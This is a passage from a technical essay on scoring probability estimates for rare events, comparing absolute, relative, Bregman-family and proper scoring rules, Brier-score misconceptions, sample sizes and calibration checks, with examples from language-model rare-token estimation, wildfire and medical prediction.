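An MAE can only be interpreted relative to the size of the true probabilities p. Even an MAE of 0.00001 would be useless if the true probabilities were around one in a million, because the average error would be about ten times as large as the probabilities themselves.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report errors that are small in both absolute and relative terms. Their method estimates how often small random changes to an image of a handwritten digit will change a classifier's answer. On 100 test images, the average true probability, measured with a million random changes per image, was about 0.0040. Five versions of the method had MAEs between 0.000011 and 0.000015, less than 0.4% of that average. An older method had an MAE of 0.0057, which is worse than the 0.0040 that would result from reporting 0 for every image. Its average estimate was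 0.0096, more than twice the true average.

Even the comparison with 0.0040 can mislead, because 0.0040 is an average over images. If every image had a probability near 0.0040, reference values from a million trials would typically be off by about 0.00005, so an MAE of 0.000011 would be implausibly low. More likely, a few images with high failure rates account for most of the average. If four images failed 10% of the time and the rest almost never, the average would still be 0.0040, but noise in the reference values would contribute only about 0.00001 to the MAE. The MAE would then mostly reflect those four images, whose failure rates are easier to estimate, and could hide large relative errors on the others.

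Wang and colleagues' results show some sign of this. They count between 20 and 37 of the 100 images as false positives for their method, apparently meaning that it reported some chance of failure for those images but the million trials produced no failures.

### Ratios and logarithms

One remedy is to look at q/p, the ratio of predicted to true probability. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, did this when they tested a method for estimating the chance of an attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001. In one test the true probability was 0.001, so an estimate of 0 would have had an absolute error of just 0.001. They therefore reported the average ratio as well as the MAE. The average ratio was close to 1 once they had a few hundred observations.

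Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average ratio. A model that outputs 2p for half of the cases and 0 for the other half has an average ratio of exactly 1, so the ratio can check for overall bias but can't measure error.

Squaring the difference of logarithms, (ln q − ln p)², stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling. A tenfold error in either direction gives 5.3, whatever the size of p. But the measure is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can sometimes lower their expected error by reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose the evidence makes a failure probability of 0.01 and one of 0.0001 equally likely. The overall chance of failure is their average, 0.00505, but the estimate with the lowest expected squared log error is their geometric mean, 0.001, about a fifth of the correct value.

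Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss for their work on rare outputs of language models:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

It is a proper scoring rule, so the best estimate in the example above is 0.00505. It also depends only on the ratio p/q, which suits probabilities that range from 10^-9 to 10^-5. With squared error, a tenfold overestimate for the most common token in that range would add 100 million times as much to the total as a tenfold overestimate for the rarest, so the common tokens would determine almost all of the average.

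The loss is much larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9, so one such underestimate can outweigh more than 160 overestimates by the same factor.

The choice of measure also changes which cases matter. For the constant model in the worked example, the share of the total error that comes from the 1,000 high-risk cases is:

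| Measure | Share from high-risk cases |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 90% |
| KL divergence (true probability first) | 67% |
| MAE | 50% |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 32% |
| Squared log error | 9% |

A researcher trying to improve this model will work on the high-risk cases if they use squared error and on the low-risk cases if they use squared log error.

An estimate of 0 makes both the squared log error and the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. They used the true probabilities to fit the curve, and Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in a real application.

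### A loss with an adjustable penalty

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of measures called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For one case it is the integral

∫ (t − p) (t + e)^−a dt, from t = p to t = q

where a controls the penalty for underestimates and e is a small positive shift (not the base of natural logarithms). The loss adds up the distance from the truth at every value t between p and q, with more weight on small values of t when a is large.

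The integral also shows that the loss is the extra harm from relying on q instead of p, added up over all thresholds t. The weight (t + e)^−a sets how much each threshold matters. As before, if a false alarm does harm t and a miss does harm 1 − t, the best threshold is t. Acting on a case has an expected harm of t(1 − p) and not acting has an expected harm of (1 − t)p, a difference of t − p. If t lies between p and q, someone who relies on q makes the wrong decision and does |t − p| of extra harm. For any other t, the error in q doesn't change the decision.

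Without the shift, several familiar measures are special cases. The table shows the penalty for a tenfold error, leaving out the part that depends only on p.

| a | Measure | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the squared error | 40.5 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| 1 | KL divergence, approximately, for small p | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| 1.5 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 | infinite |
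| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |

A tenfold overestimate covers a longer stretch of the probability scale than a tenfold underestimate (9p compared with 0.9p), which raises its penalty. But the weight is greater at small values of t, which raises the penalty for underestimates. The two effects balance exactly at a = 1.5.

In the KL row, the penalty for a tenfold overestimate of a rare event is almost five times the penalty for a tenfold underestimate. This is a little surprising because KL is known for penalizing underestimates heavily, and its penalty does grow without limit as q approaches 0.

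The shift keeps the weight finite at t = 0, but it makes the balance at a = 1.5 slightly inexact. An estimate of 0 therefore gets a large but finite penalty, whose size depends on e. With the value of e that Parulekar and Liu use for a = 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. Scores for methods that often return 0 therefore depend partly on the choice of e. When Parulekar and Liu varied e over four orders of magnitude, those scores changed steeply, but the result of their main comparison, between two methods that rarely return 0, still held.

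Multiplying each loss by p^(a − 2) before averaging over many events stops the more common events from dominating the average. An optional second factor gives extra weight to the rarest events.

### Two estimators that change places

Parulekar and Liu tested the loss on Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare tokens from three small language models. Wu and Hilton's estimation method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's newer method is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

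Which one is better depends on a.

| Language model | Older, a = 1.5 | Newer, a = 1.5 | Older, a = 2 | Newer, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, the newer method does better on two models and roughly ties on the third, where it did badly on one kind of input, strings of hexadecimal digits. When underestimates are penalized more, the older method does better on all three. This reversal is not specific to the new loss, since the newer method also does better on squared log error and worse on the Itakura–Saito loss.

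Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on its use, with the older method suiting audits for catastrophic risks. That seems reasonable, but both methods look much weaker against a simple baseline. All the true probabilities lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so an estimate of 10^-7 for every token is wrong by at most a factor of 100. With a = 1.5, its loss is at most 16.2. With a = 2, an estimate of 10^-6 for every token has a loss of at most 6.7. Both bounds are lower than every average in the table for the same value of a.

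This baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the range of the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Wu and Hilton found that their methods beat the best constant estimate, but only after the adjustment that relies on the true probabilities. The averages also depend heavily on a few very bad estimates, so the newer method may still be much better than a constant for a typical token. Even so, the older method's better result at a = 2 seems to reflect high guesses more than an ability to tell rare tokens from very rare ones.

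The problem gets worse as a increases. Parulekar and Liu suggest values of 3 to 6 for catastrophic-risk audits. At a = 4, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 1,750 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate, so a few tokens could determine the ranking.

### Which errors matter for which decisions

Absolute error is the right measure when people add probabilities up. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 9,000 patients a risk of 10^-5 when the true risk is 10^-6. Every prediction is ten times too high, which a relative measure would count as a serious failure, but the expected number of events is only 0.08 too high, which would not change any staffing plan.

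Relative error matters when an event has a very large number of chances to occur. If a language model answers a billion questions a day, a failure probability of 10^-9 per question means about one failure a day and 10^-7 means about 100, although the two probabilities differ by only about 10^-7. Relative error also matters when the harm from one event is so great that people should act on a tiny probability, because the thresholds for acting are then tiny too.

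For yes-or-no decisions, treating each Bregman loss as a weighting of decision thresholds gives a more exact answer. Squared error weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally, so it is a poor guide for rare disasters, where most of those thresholds lie far above any probability the model should output. For small probabilities, KL gives about equal weight to each factor of ten. The Itakura–Saito loss gives 100,000 times as much total weight to thresholds between 10^-6 and 10^-5 as to those between 0.1 and 1. Someone who knows roughly which thresholds they will face can choose the weighting to match. MAE isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't correspond to any weighting of thresholds. Its main advantage is that it is easy to understand.

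Many uses fall in between. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 for each event in the worked example. The correct premiums, before costs and profit, are 10 for a low-risk customer and 910 for a high-risk one. The constant model charges everyone 100. Total premiums match total expected claims, so at first the insurer breaks even. But low-risk customers are paying ten times the correct premium, and a competitor with better probabilities can easily win them over. The insurer would then be left with 1,000 customers who each pay 100 but cost it an average of 910 in claims.

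## Scoring predictions against outcomes when the truth is unknown

With real data, researchers can compare a predicted probability q only with a record of which events happened. Averaging over many cases can still show which of two models is closer to the truth if the comparison uses squared error or KL divergence, but this fails badly for MAE.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the prediction q and the outcome y. It is proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, consider this property critically important because it encourages honest forecasts. Under a proper rule, someone who believes the chance is 3% cannot expect to gain by reporting 1% or 10%.

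The Brier score, the average of (q − y)², is strictly proper, and the proof is short. The event happens with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − q)², and otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Averaging over all cases gives

expected Brier score = mean of (q − p)² + mean of p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared error against the truth. The second comes from the randomness of the outcomes and is the same for every model. If two models predict the same cases, subtracting one Brier score from the other cancels the second term and leaves an estimate of the difference in their squared error against the truth, even though p is unknown in every case. The expected score therefore ranks all models by their squared distance from the truth. Hoessly (2026) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in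 binary prediction models* that this is more than strict propriety requires, which is only that the perfect model rank first.

Log loss works the same way. Its penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and the expected penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = KL divergence + [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

with the true probability first in the KL divergence. The bracket doesn't depend on the model, so differences in log loss estimate differences in KL divergence.

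The table shows the expected scores of the four models in the worked example. The last column is the average of |q − y|.

| Model | Brier score | Log loss | MAE against outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.00917 | 0.0376 | 0.0183 |
| Constant | 0.00990 | 0.0560 | 0.0198 |
| Zero | 0.01000 | infinite | 0.0100 |
| Memorising | 0.01818 | infinite | 0.0182 |

The constant model's Brier score is 0.00073 higher than the accurate model's, which is exactly its mean squared error against the truth.

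### Absolute error against outcomes

Replacing the square with an absolute value may look harmless, but it makes the score improper. The expected value of |q − y| is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

For any event less likely than not, 1 − 2p is positive, so raising q always raises the expected error. The best prediction is therefore 0, whether p is 0.001 or 0.4. The expected error is again lowest at the median outcome, which is "no" whenever the chance of "yes" is below one half.

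MAE against true probabilities also favours low predictions, but it gives a perfect model a perfect score. MAE against outcomes gives the zero model a better score (0.0100) than the accurate model (0.0183). Even the memorising model scores slightly better than the accurate one.

Researchers do use it to judge probabilities. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada*, compare eight models that predict whether a square kilometre will burn the next day, and report mean squared error and MAE as measures of the accuracy of the probabilities. Their only targets are satellite fire records coded as 0 or 1, so the MAE must be against outcomes and the mean squared error is the Brier score. Their own model has the lowest value of both, so the main result doesn't depend on the choice. Among the other models, two pairs change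 places. S_Mamba and TSMixer are almost level on both measures, but the gaps are wider for the second pair:

| Model | Brier score | MAE against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoformer | 0.138 | 0.235 |
| iTransformer | 0.160 | 0.206 |

The iTransformer model has a smaller mean absolute error (MAE) but a larger mean squared error, so it has more very small errors and more very large ones. We would expect this from a model that pushes its predictions towards 0 and 1, which tends to lower MAE.

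Fires were common in this test because the researchers sampled only two non-fire cases for each fire, although their published rates imply a ratio closer to one to one. If fires had appeared at their natural frequency, a model that always output 0 would very likely have had a lower MAE than all eight tested.

### Why a low score means little

When events are rare, a forecaster can get a low Brier score without any skill. In the worked example, the zero model scores 0.01 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always predicts the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for a base rate of 50%, 0.0099 for 1% and about 0.001 for 0.1%.

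The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing a model with the constant prediction:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

The accurate model has a skill of 7.4%, the constant model 0%, the zero model −1% and the memorising model −84%. The accurate model predicts every true probability exactly, yet its score is only 7.4% lower than the constant model's. The other 92.6% of the constant model's score is due to chance, which no model with the same input could remove.

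The achievable skill usually shrinks further as events get rarer. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) uses a simple model of extreme weather in which a variable such as wind speed is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. When the two parts vary equally, the best possible skill is roughly proportional to the cube root of the base rate, so it is about a tenth as high for an event 1,000 times rarer. A classifier trained on yes-or-no outcomes does worse still, because its errors grow relative to the base rate as events get rarer and can make its skill negative.

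Averaging scores over common and rare events hides skill on the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. Always predicting the base rates gives an average Brier score of about 0.149. Answering every rare question correctly with a prediction of 0 or 1 lowers the average only to 0.125. A forecaster could gain as much on the common questions by knowing which half had a 72% chance and which half had a 28% chance.

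Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, for example, someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even if they know the chance exactly. In the worked example, an accurate model that skipped the 1,000 high-risk cases would improve its score ninefold, to 0.001, while ignoring the cases that matter most.

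### Five misconceptions

Hoessly describes five common mistakes about the Brier score in medical research, all of which also apply to the worked example.

- People think that a score of 0 means a perfect model. A score of 0 requires predictions of exactly 0 or 1 that all turn out right. In a sample of 100 cases from the worked example, the zero model gets a score of 0 more than a third of the time, because no event happens. The accurate model never does.
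- People think that a lower score always means a better model. This fails when the models have different test cases. Perfect predictions have an expected score of 0.25 if everyone's risk is 50%, about 0.17 if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0 if half the people have a risk of 0 and half have a risk of 100%. The base rate is 50% in all three populations.
- People think that a low score means good calibration. Hoessly compares perfect predictions for two patients with risks of 30% and 70% with predictions of 44% and 100% for two patients with risks of 20% and 80%. Hoessly gives the second pair a slightly better score, though by the formula above both come to 0.21. Either way, predictions that are 22 percentage points too high on average do no worse than perfect ones.
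- People think that a score close to b(1 − b) means a useless model. If all 10,000 cases had a true probability of 0.01, the constant model would be perfect and would still score 0.0099.
- People think that a reasonable model can't score worse than b(1 − b), with b taken from the test data. With 270 low-risk and 30 high-risk cases, the accurate model does so about 23% of the time, whenever the high-risk group happens to have fewer than two events.

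Hoessly supports these points with simulations of 300 or 1,000 patients, repeated 5,000 times for each setting. The true risks come from standard distributions in some simulations and from models fitted to a US health survey in others. In one comparison, predictions with deliberate errors for a population with mostly low risks usually scored better than predictions of smoking that exactly matched the true risks.

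Hoessly expects the last two mistakes to be less common in practice, because they arise mainly in small samples and the median study of a clinical prediction model has 1,250 patients. This is less reassuring for rare events, because a study of that size has only 12 or 13 events if the base rate is 1%.

### How many cases a comparison needs

The Brier scores of the accurate and constant models differ by 0.00073. To see how much data it takes to detect this, consider how much one case adds to the accurate model's lead:

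| Case | Change in the accurate model's lead |
|---|---|
| High risk, event | +0.1538 |
| High risk, no event | −0.0082 |
| Low risk, event | −0.0179 |
| Low risk, no event | +0.0001 |

Almost all of the lead comes from events in the high-risk group, and each one outweighs about 19 high-risk cases without an event. The average of these changes is 0.00073 and their standard deviation is 0.0149. With n cases, the standard error of the average is 0.0149/√n, and the gap equals two standard errors when

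n = (2 × 0.0149 / 0.00073)² ≈ 1,700

A sample of 1,700 cases, with about 17 events, is a bare minimum, because the observed gap will be smaller than expected in about half of all samples. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level requires about 3,300 cases and 33 events.

These figures assume that both models make predictions for the same cases. On 10,000 cases, the accurate model's score has a standard error of 0.00084, which is larger than the gap between the models. Most of this variation comes from how many events happen to occur, which affects both scores and largely cancels in the difference between them, leaving a standard error of only 0.00015. If each model were scored on a separate sample, detecting the gap would take about 125,000 cases per model instead of 1,700. This is a strong practical reason to follow Hoessly's advice to compare Brier scores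 only on the same data.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Fires on neighbouring squares and repeated visits by one patient are not, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Lerch and colleagues describe the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error and can allow for dependence between cases that are close in time.

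Log loss needs fewer cases here. The same calculation gives about 590 cases, with about six events, although a normal approximation is crude with so few events. In theory, log loss has an advantage because the total difference in log loss between two models is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities they gave to the whole set of outcomes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test is better at telling two models apart than one based on this ratio, as long as one of the models is exactly right. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on log loss came close to this theoretical limit. The lemma's guarantee doesn't hold when both models are wrong, as they usually are.

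### The dispute over small probabilities

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that there are infinitely many strictly proper scores and that they can rank imperfect models differently. For rare events, the scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a probability that is far too low.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a true chance of 10%. One forecaster says 0 and another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because the first forecast is "a disaster" and the second is only a bit high. Likewise, if the true chance is one in 1,000, a forecast of 0 scores better than a forecast of one in 400. In general, 0 scores better than any forecast that is more than twice the true probability, because 0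 is closer to the true probability.

Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood, which for independent cases ranks models in the same order as log loss. A forecast of 0 then gets the worst possible score once the event happens. But log loss doesn't fully match Jewson's intuition either. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 25% has a lower expected log loss than any forecast below about 2.3%, but a higher one than a forecast of 3%, even though 3% is off by a larger factor.

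Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition. Whether the intuition is right depends on the decisions people will make. Someone who relies on the forecast of 0 makes the wrong choice if their threshold for acting is below 10%, and someone who relies on 25% does so if their threshold is between 10% and 25%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes the forecast of 25% more because its range is longer. When a danger is serious and the precaution is cheap, thresholds are low and Jewson's intuition is right. For someone who would act only above 15%, the forecast of 0 is more useful.

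*Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010) argues that a good score should add up across forecasts, be strictly proper, and depend only on the probability given to what happened (locality). It shows that these requirements lead to the logarithmic score, and that the Brier score approximates the logarithmic score for forecasts of a single event.

The argument from locality is weaker for yes-or-no events than for events with several possible outcomes. If a weather forecast gives separate probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather, its Brier score on a rainy day depends partly on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between snow and dry weather. With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the Brier score is local too, and locality gives no reason to reject it.

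When q is close to p, the KL divergence is about (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), which is the squared error divided by twice the variance of the outcome. The same small absolute error therefore counts about 83 times as much for a low-risk case in the worked example as for a high-risk one. The approximation fails for very poor predictions. For example, if the prediction is 0 for an event that can happen, the KL divergence is infinite but the approximation is finite.

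Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, had already argued the opposite. Selten objects that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to small differences between tiny probabilities, and that a single event that occurs after being given a probability of 0 outweighs any amount of good forecasting elsewhere. Selten also wants the penalty for predicting q when the truth is p to equal the penalty for predicting p when the truth is q. Squared error has this symmetry, but KL divergence doesn't. KL divergence is 0.367 when the prediction is 0.001 and the truth is 0.1, but 0.100 when the two are swapped.

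The symmetry requirement is hard to justify for rare disasters, where the two mistakes have very different consequences. The objection about sensitivity is stronger, especially when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, but one in 1,000 non-events is mistakenly recorded as an event. Predicting the true probability then gives a worse expected log loss (about 0.0138) than predicting 0.001 (about 0.0079). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also shows that, under log loss, errors in the outcomes can reward forecasters for keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1. The Brier score has the same bias, but in this example the two predictions' expected scores differ by only about one millionth.

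Log loss, like the Brier score, can favor underestimates even when they do more harm than overestimates. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider a disease that affects 20% of patients and is dangerous to miss but easy to treat. They take a well-calibrated model and shift its predictions up or down by the same amount in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). The model that underestimates risk gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.154 versus 0.171, although overestimating is safer for these patients. Log loss would rank the two models in the same order, because it penalizes a moderate overestimate of a low probability more than an underestimate of the same size in log-odds.

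Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. For a decision threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / all patients

At a threshold of 5%, the overestimating model has a net benefit of 0.158 and the underestimating one 0.148, so net benefit ranks them correctly. But net benefit at a single threshold has the same weakness as F1 and can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. It is useful when the decision threshold is known in advance.

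Log loss seems the better default for comparing rare-event probabilities, provided that the outcome records are reliable and the researchers fix any minimum probability before seeing the results. The Brier score is useful for checking whether a few extreme predictions decide the ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting both, along with calibration.

### Scoring only the cases where the event happened

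If a model is judged only on the cases where an event occurred, always predicting the event is a winning strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. The public often judges forecasts this way after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, though the scientists later won their appeal.

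The reason is simple for yes-or-no predictions. If y is always 1, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1 whatever the true probability. The inflated model from earlier, whose predictions are all five times too high, shows how misleading this can be:

| Model | Brier score, all cases | Brier score, events only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.0092 | 0.84 |
| Inflated fivefold | 0.0224 | 0.36 |

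On all cases, the inflated model is worse than even the memorising one. On events only, it easily beats the accurate model.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 observations of a continuous quantity. One forecaster knew the true distribution of each observation, and an "extremist" used the same distribution but shifted it upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the observations. The extremist's average log score was much worse over all observations (5.90 compared with 1.22) but better on the highest 5% (1.88 compared with 2.30). The effect disappeared when the observations were highly predictable, but rare events seldom are, so the problem is likely to arise for them.

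Giving events extra weight without dropping the other cases causes a milder version of the problem. If each event counts w times as much as a non-event, the prediction with the best expected Brier score or log loss is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When cases where the event happens get a weight of 50, the prediction that scores best for a case with a true probability of 1% is 34%. This is why training with heavy weights on burning patches raised the outputs of two models in *WildfireSpreadBench*.

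A score can emphasize extremes and still be proper. For forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall, Lerch and colleagues describe scores that give more weight to the upper part of the predicted distribution, whatever the outcome is. Under these scores, the perfect forecaster again ranks ahead of the extremist. For yes-or-no predictions, giving more weight to low decision thresholds serves a similar purpose and also keeps the score proper. But the extra emphasis may not help identify the better model. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, ordinary log loss usually detected the better forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did.

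Selecting cases by their predictions, unlike selecting them by their outcomes, does not bias a test of a model's accuracy. If the model is accurate, about 91 of every 1,000 cases with a prediction of 0.091 should end in an event, and anyone with enough recorded outcomes can check whether they do.

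## Calibration and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if, for each probability q that it predicts, the event happens in a fraction q of the cases given that prediction. The accurate model and the constant model in the worked example are both perfectly calibrated. Events follow 9.1% of the accurate model's predictions of 0.091 and 1% of the constant model's predictions of 0.01. However, the constant model gives every case the wrong probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, quote several well-known works that treat a calibrated output as if it were the true probability.

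### Expected calibration error

Most models rarely output exactly the same number twice, so measuring calibration means grouping cases with similar predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the mean prediction in each group with the share of cases in which the event happened, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |event frequency − mean prediction|

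Equal-width groups cut the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as ten intervals of 0.1. Liu and colleagues use equal-count groups instead. They sort the cases by prediction and cut the list into parts of the same size.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical axis. If a model is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the predictions are too high.

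With ten equal-width groups and enough data to remove chance, the four models score as follows.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 |
| Constant | 0 |
| Zero | 0.010 |
| Memorising | 0.018 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) means little until it is compared with the base rate, because a model that assigns every case a probability of zero has an ECE equal to the base rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, that model's ECE is only 0.01 for an event with a base rate of 1%, and 0.001 for one with a base rate of 0.1%.

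With rare events, equal-width groups also put nearly every case in the lowest group. The accurate model's predictions are all below 0.1, so ECE only compares their average with the overall event rate. Suppose another model gives 0.011 to the low-risk cases and 0.001 to the high-risk ones. It ranks the two groups backwards, but its predictions add up to the correct total of 100 events, so its ECE is also 0. Ten equal-count groups would reveal the error, giving an ECE of 0.018.

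Some versions of ECE use the midpoint of each interval instead of the mean prediction. *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?* (Kumar, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the midpoint as the usual choice for the calibration curve. This is harmless when predictions are spread evenly over each interval, but not when events are rare. The midpoint of the lowest interval is 0.05, so the accurate model and the zero model would both get an ECE of 0.04, because the calculation uses only the midpoint and the event frequency.

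Liu and colleagues also describe two measures related to ECE. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, so it is very sensitive to groups with few cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov error needs no groups. To compute it, one sorts the cases by prediction and keeps a running total of predicted events minus observed ones. The error is the largest absolute value of that total divided by the number of cases. The backwards model would have an error of 0.009 by this measure.

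### Calibration error in a finite sample

In real data, chance moves each group's event rate away from its predicted probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they can't cancel, and even a perfect model gets a positive ECE. With 10,000 recorded outcomes split into ten equal groups, nine of the accurate model's groups would average one event each and the tenth would average 91. The model's ECE would average about 0.0014. The constant model gives every case the same probability, so all its cases belong in one group. Its ECE would average about 0.0008, and it would usually get the better score.

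Dai and colleagues tested this effect with exact probabilities in their peer-review and credit-risk worlds. They used multicalibration error, a stricter variant of ECE that checks calibration within subgroups, such as the companies in one sector. For each combination of a subgroup and one of ten equal-width intervals, they added up the differences between outcomes and predictions and divided by the number of cases in the whole population. The error is the largest absolute result. They used 53 subgroups in peer review and 45 in credit risk, plus the whole population.

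The experiment compared three sets of predictions on ten fresh samples at each sample size: the exact probabilities, a logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples, and the base rate for every case. The exact probabilities have a true error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size in both worlds. The estimates moved closer to the true values as the samples grew. The base-rate prediction still had a much higher estimated error than the logistic regression, although ordinary ECE would not have detected a problem with it. Checking subgroups is therefore one way to detect a constant model, but it requires more groups and makes the estimates noisier.

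Sampling noise can produce an ECE as large as the one measured. Liu and colleagues compared 11 methods in a test on cancer survival, using 158 tissue slides split into 15 equal-count groups of about ten. A perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone. The 11 methods had ECEs between 0.095 and 0.138, so the scores are almost no help in telling which method is better calibrated.

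A simple check is to treat the model's predictions as the true probabilities, draw random outcomes from them many times, and calculate ECE each time. This gives the range of scores that a calibrated model with the same predictions would get. Only an ECE above that range is evidence of miscalibration.

### Checks for low risks

Medical statisticians often begin with the ratio of expected to observed events, which is the sum of the predictions divided by the number of events. A ratio of 5 means the model predicts five times as many events as occurred, whether the base rate is 10% or 0.01%. With about 100 events, as in the worked example, chance alone would put the accurate model's ratio between about 0.84 and 1.23.

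The ratio covers only the total, so they usually add a calibration slope. It comes from fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's predictions in log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × ln(q / (1 − q))

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, with high ones too high and low ones too low, which is typical of a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is 0 when the expected and observed totals match, and negative when the model predicts too many events.

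The table adds three imperfect models to the accurate and constant ones. ECE again uses ten equal-width groups.

| Model | q, low risk | q, high risk | ECE | Expected / observed | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Inflated fivefold | 0.005 | 0.455 | 0.04 | 5 | −2.1 | 0.90 |
| Timid | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
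| Backwards | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.9 |

Of the checks in the table, only the slope detects the timid and backwards models. About 100 events are enough for this, since the standard error of the timid model's slope would then be about 0.14.

Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the zero and memorising models have no calibration slope. The memorising model has a perfect ratio of expected to observed events. Moving its predictions to 0.001 and 0.999 gives a slope of 0.17, a clear sign of overconfidence, but the value depends on the limits chosen.

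A single slope can also hide errors that cancel out across the range of predictions. A reliability diagram can show these errors if its axes are logarithmic, because an error by a given factor then looks equally large at every level of risk. On an ordinary diagram ten centimetres wide, the timid model's prediction of 0.005 is 0.4 millimetres from the correct value of 0.001. On a logarithmic axis of the same width, running from 0.0001 to 1, the distance is 17 millimetres.

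Logarithmic diagrams can't show a frequency of zero, though, and when events are rare, small groups of cases often contain none. Of the accurate model's nine low-risk groups of 1,000 cases, three or four would typically record no event. Groups with similar numbers of expected events work better. With ten expected events per group, each observed frequency is still uncertain by about a third. Cases with a prediction of exactly 0 need a separate count, since a single event among them proves the prediction wrong.

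### The part of the error that calibration misses

The constant model passes most of these checks because its errors cancel among cases that receive the same prediction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people. Half of them could have a true risk of 100% and the other half a true risk of 20%.

Let c be the average true probability among all cases with the same prediction q. The squared error against the truth then splits into two parts:

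mean of (q − p)² = mean of (q − c)² + mean of (c − p)²

Writing q − p as (q − c) + (c − p) and squaring also produces a cross term, 2(q − c)(c − p). Among cases with the same q, q − c is constant and c − p averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero.

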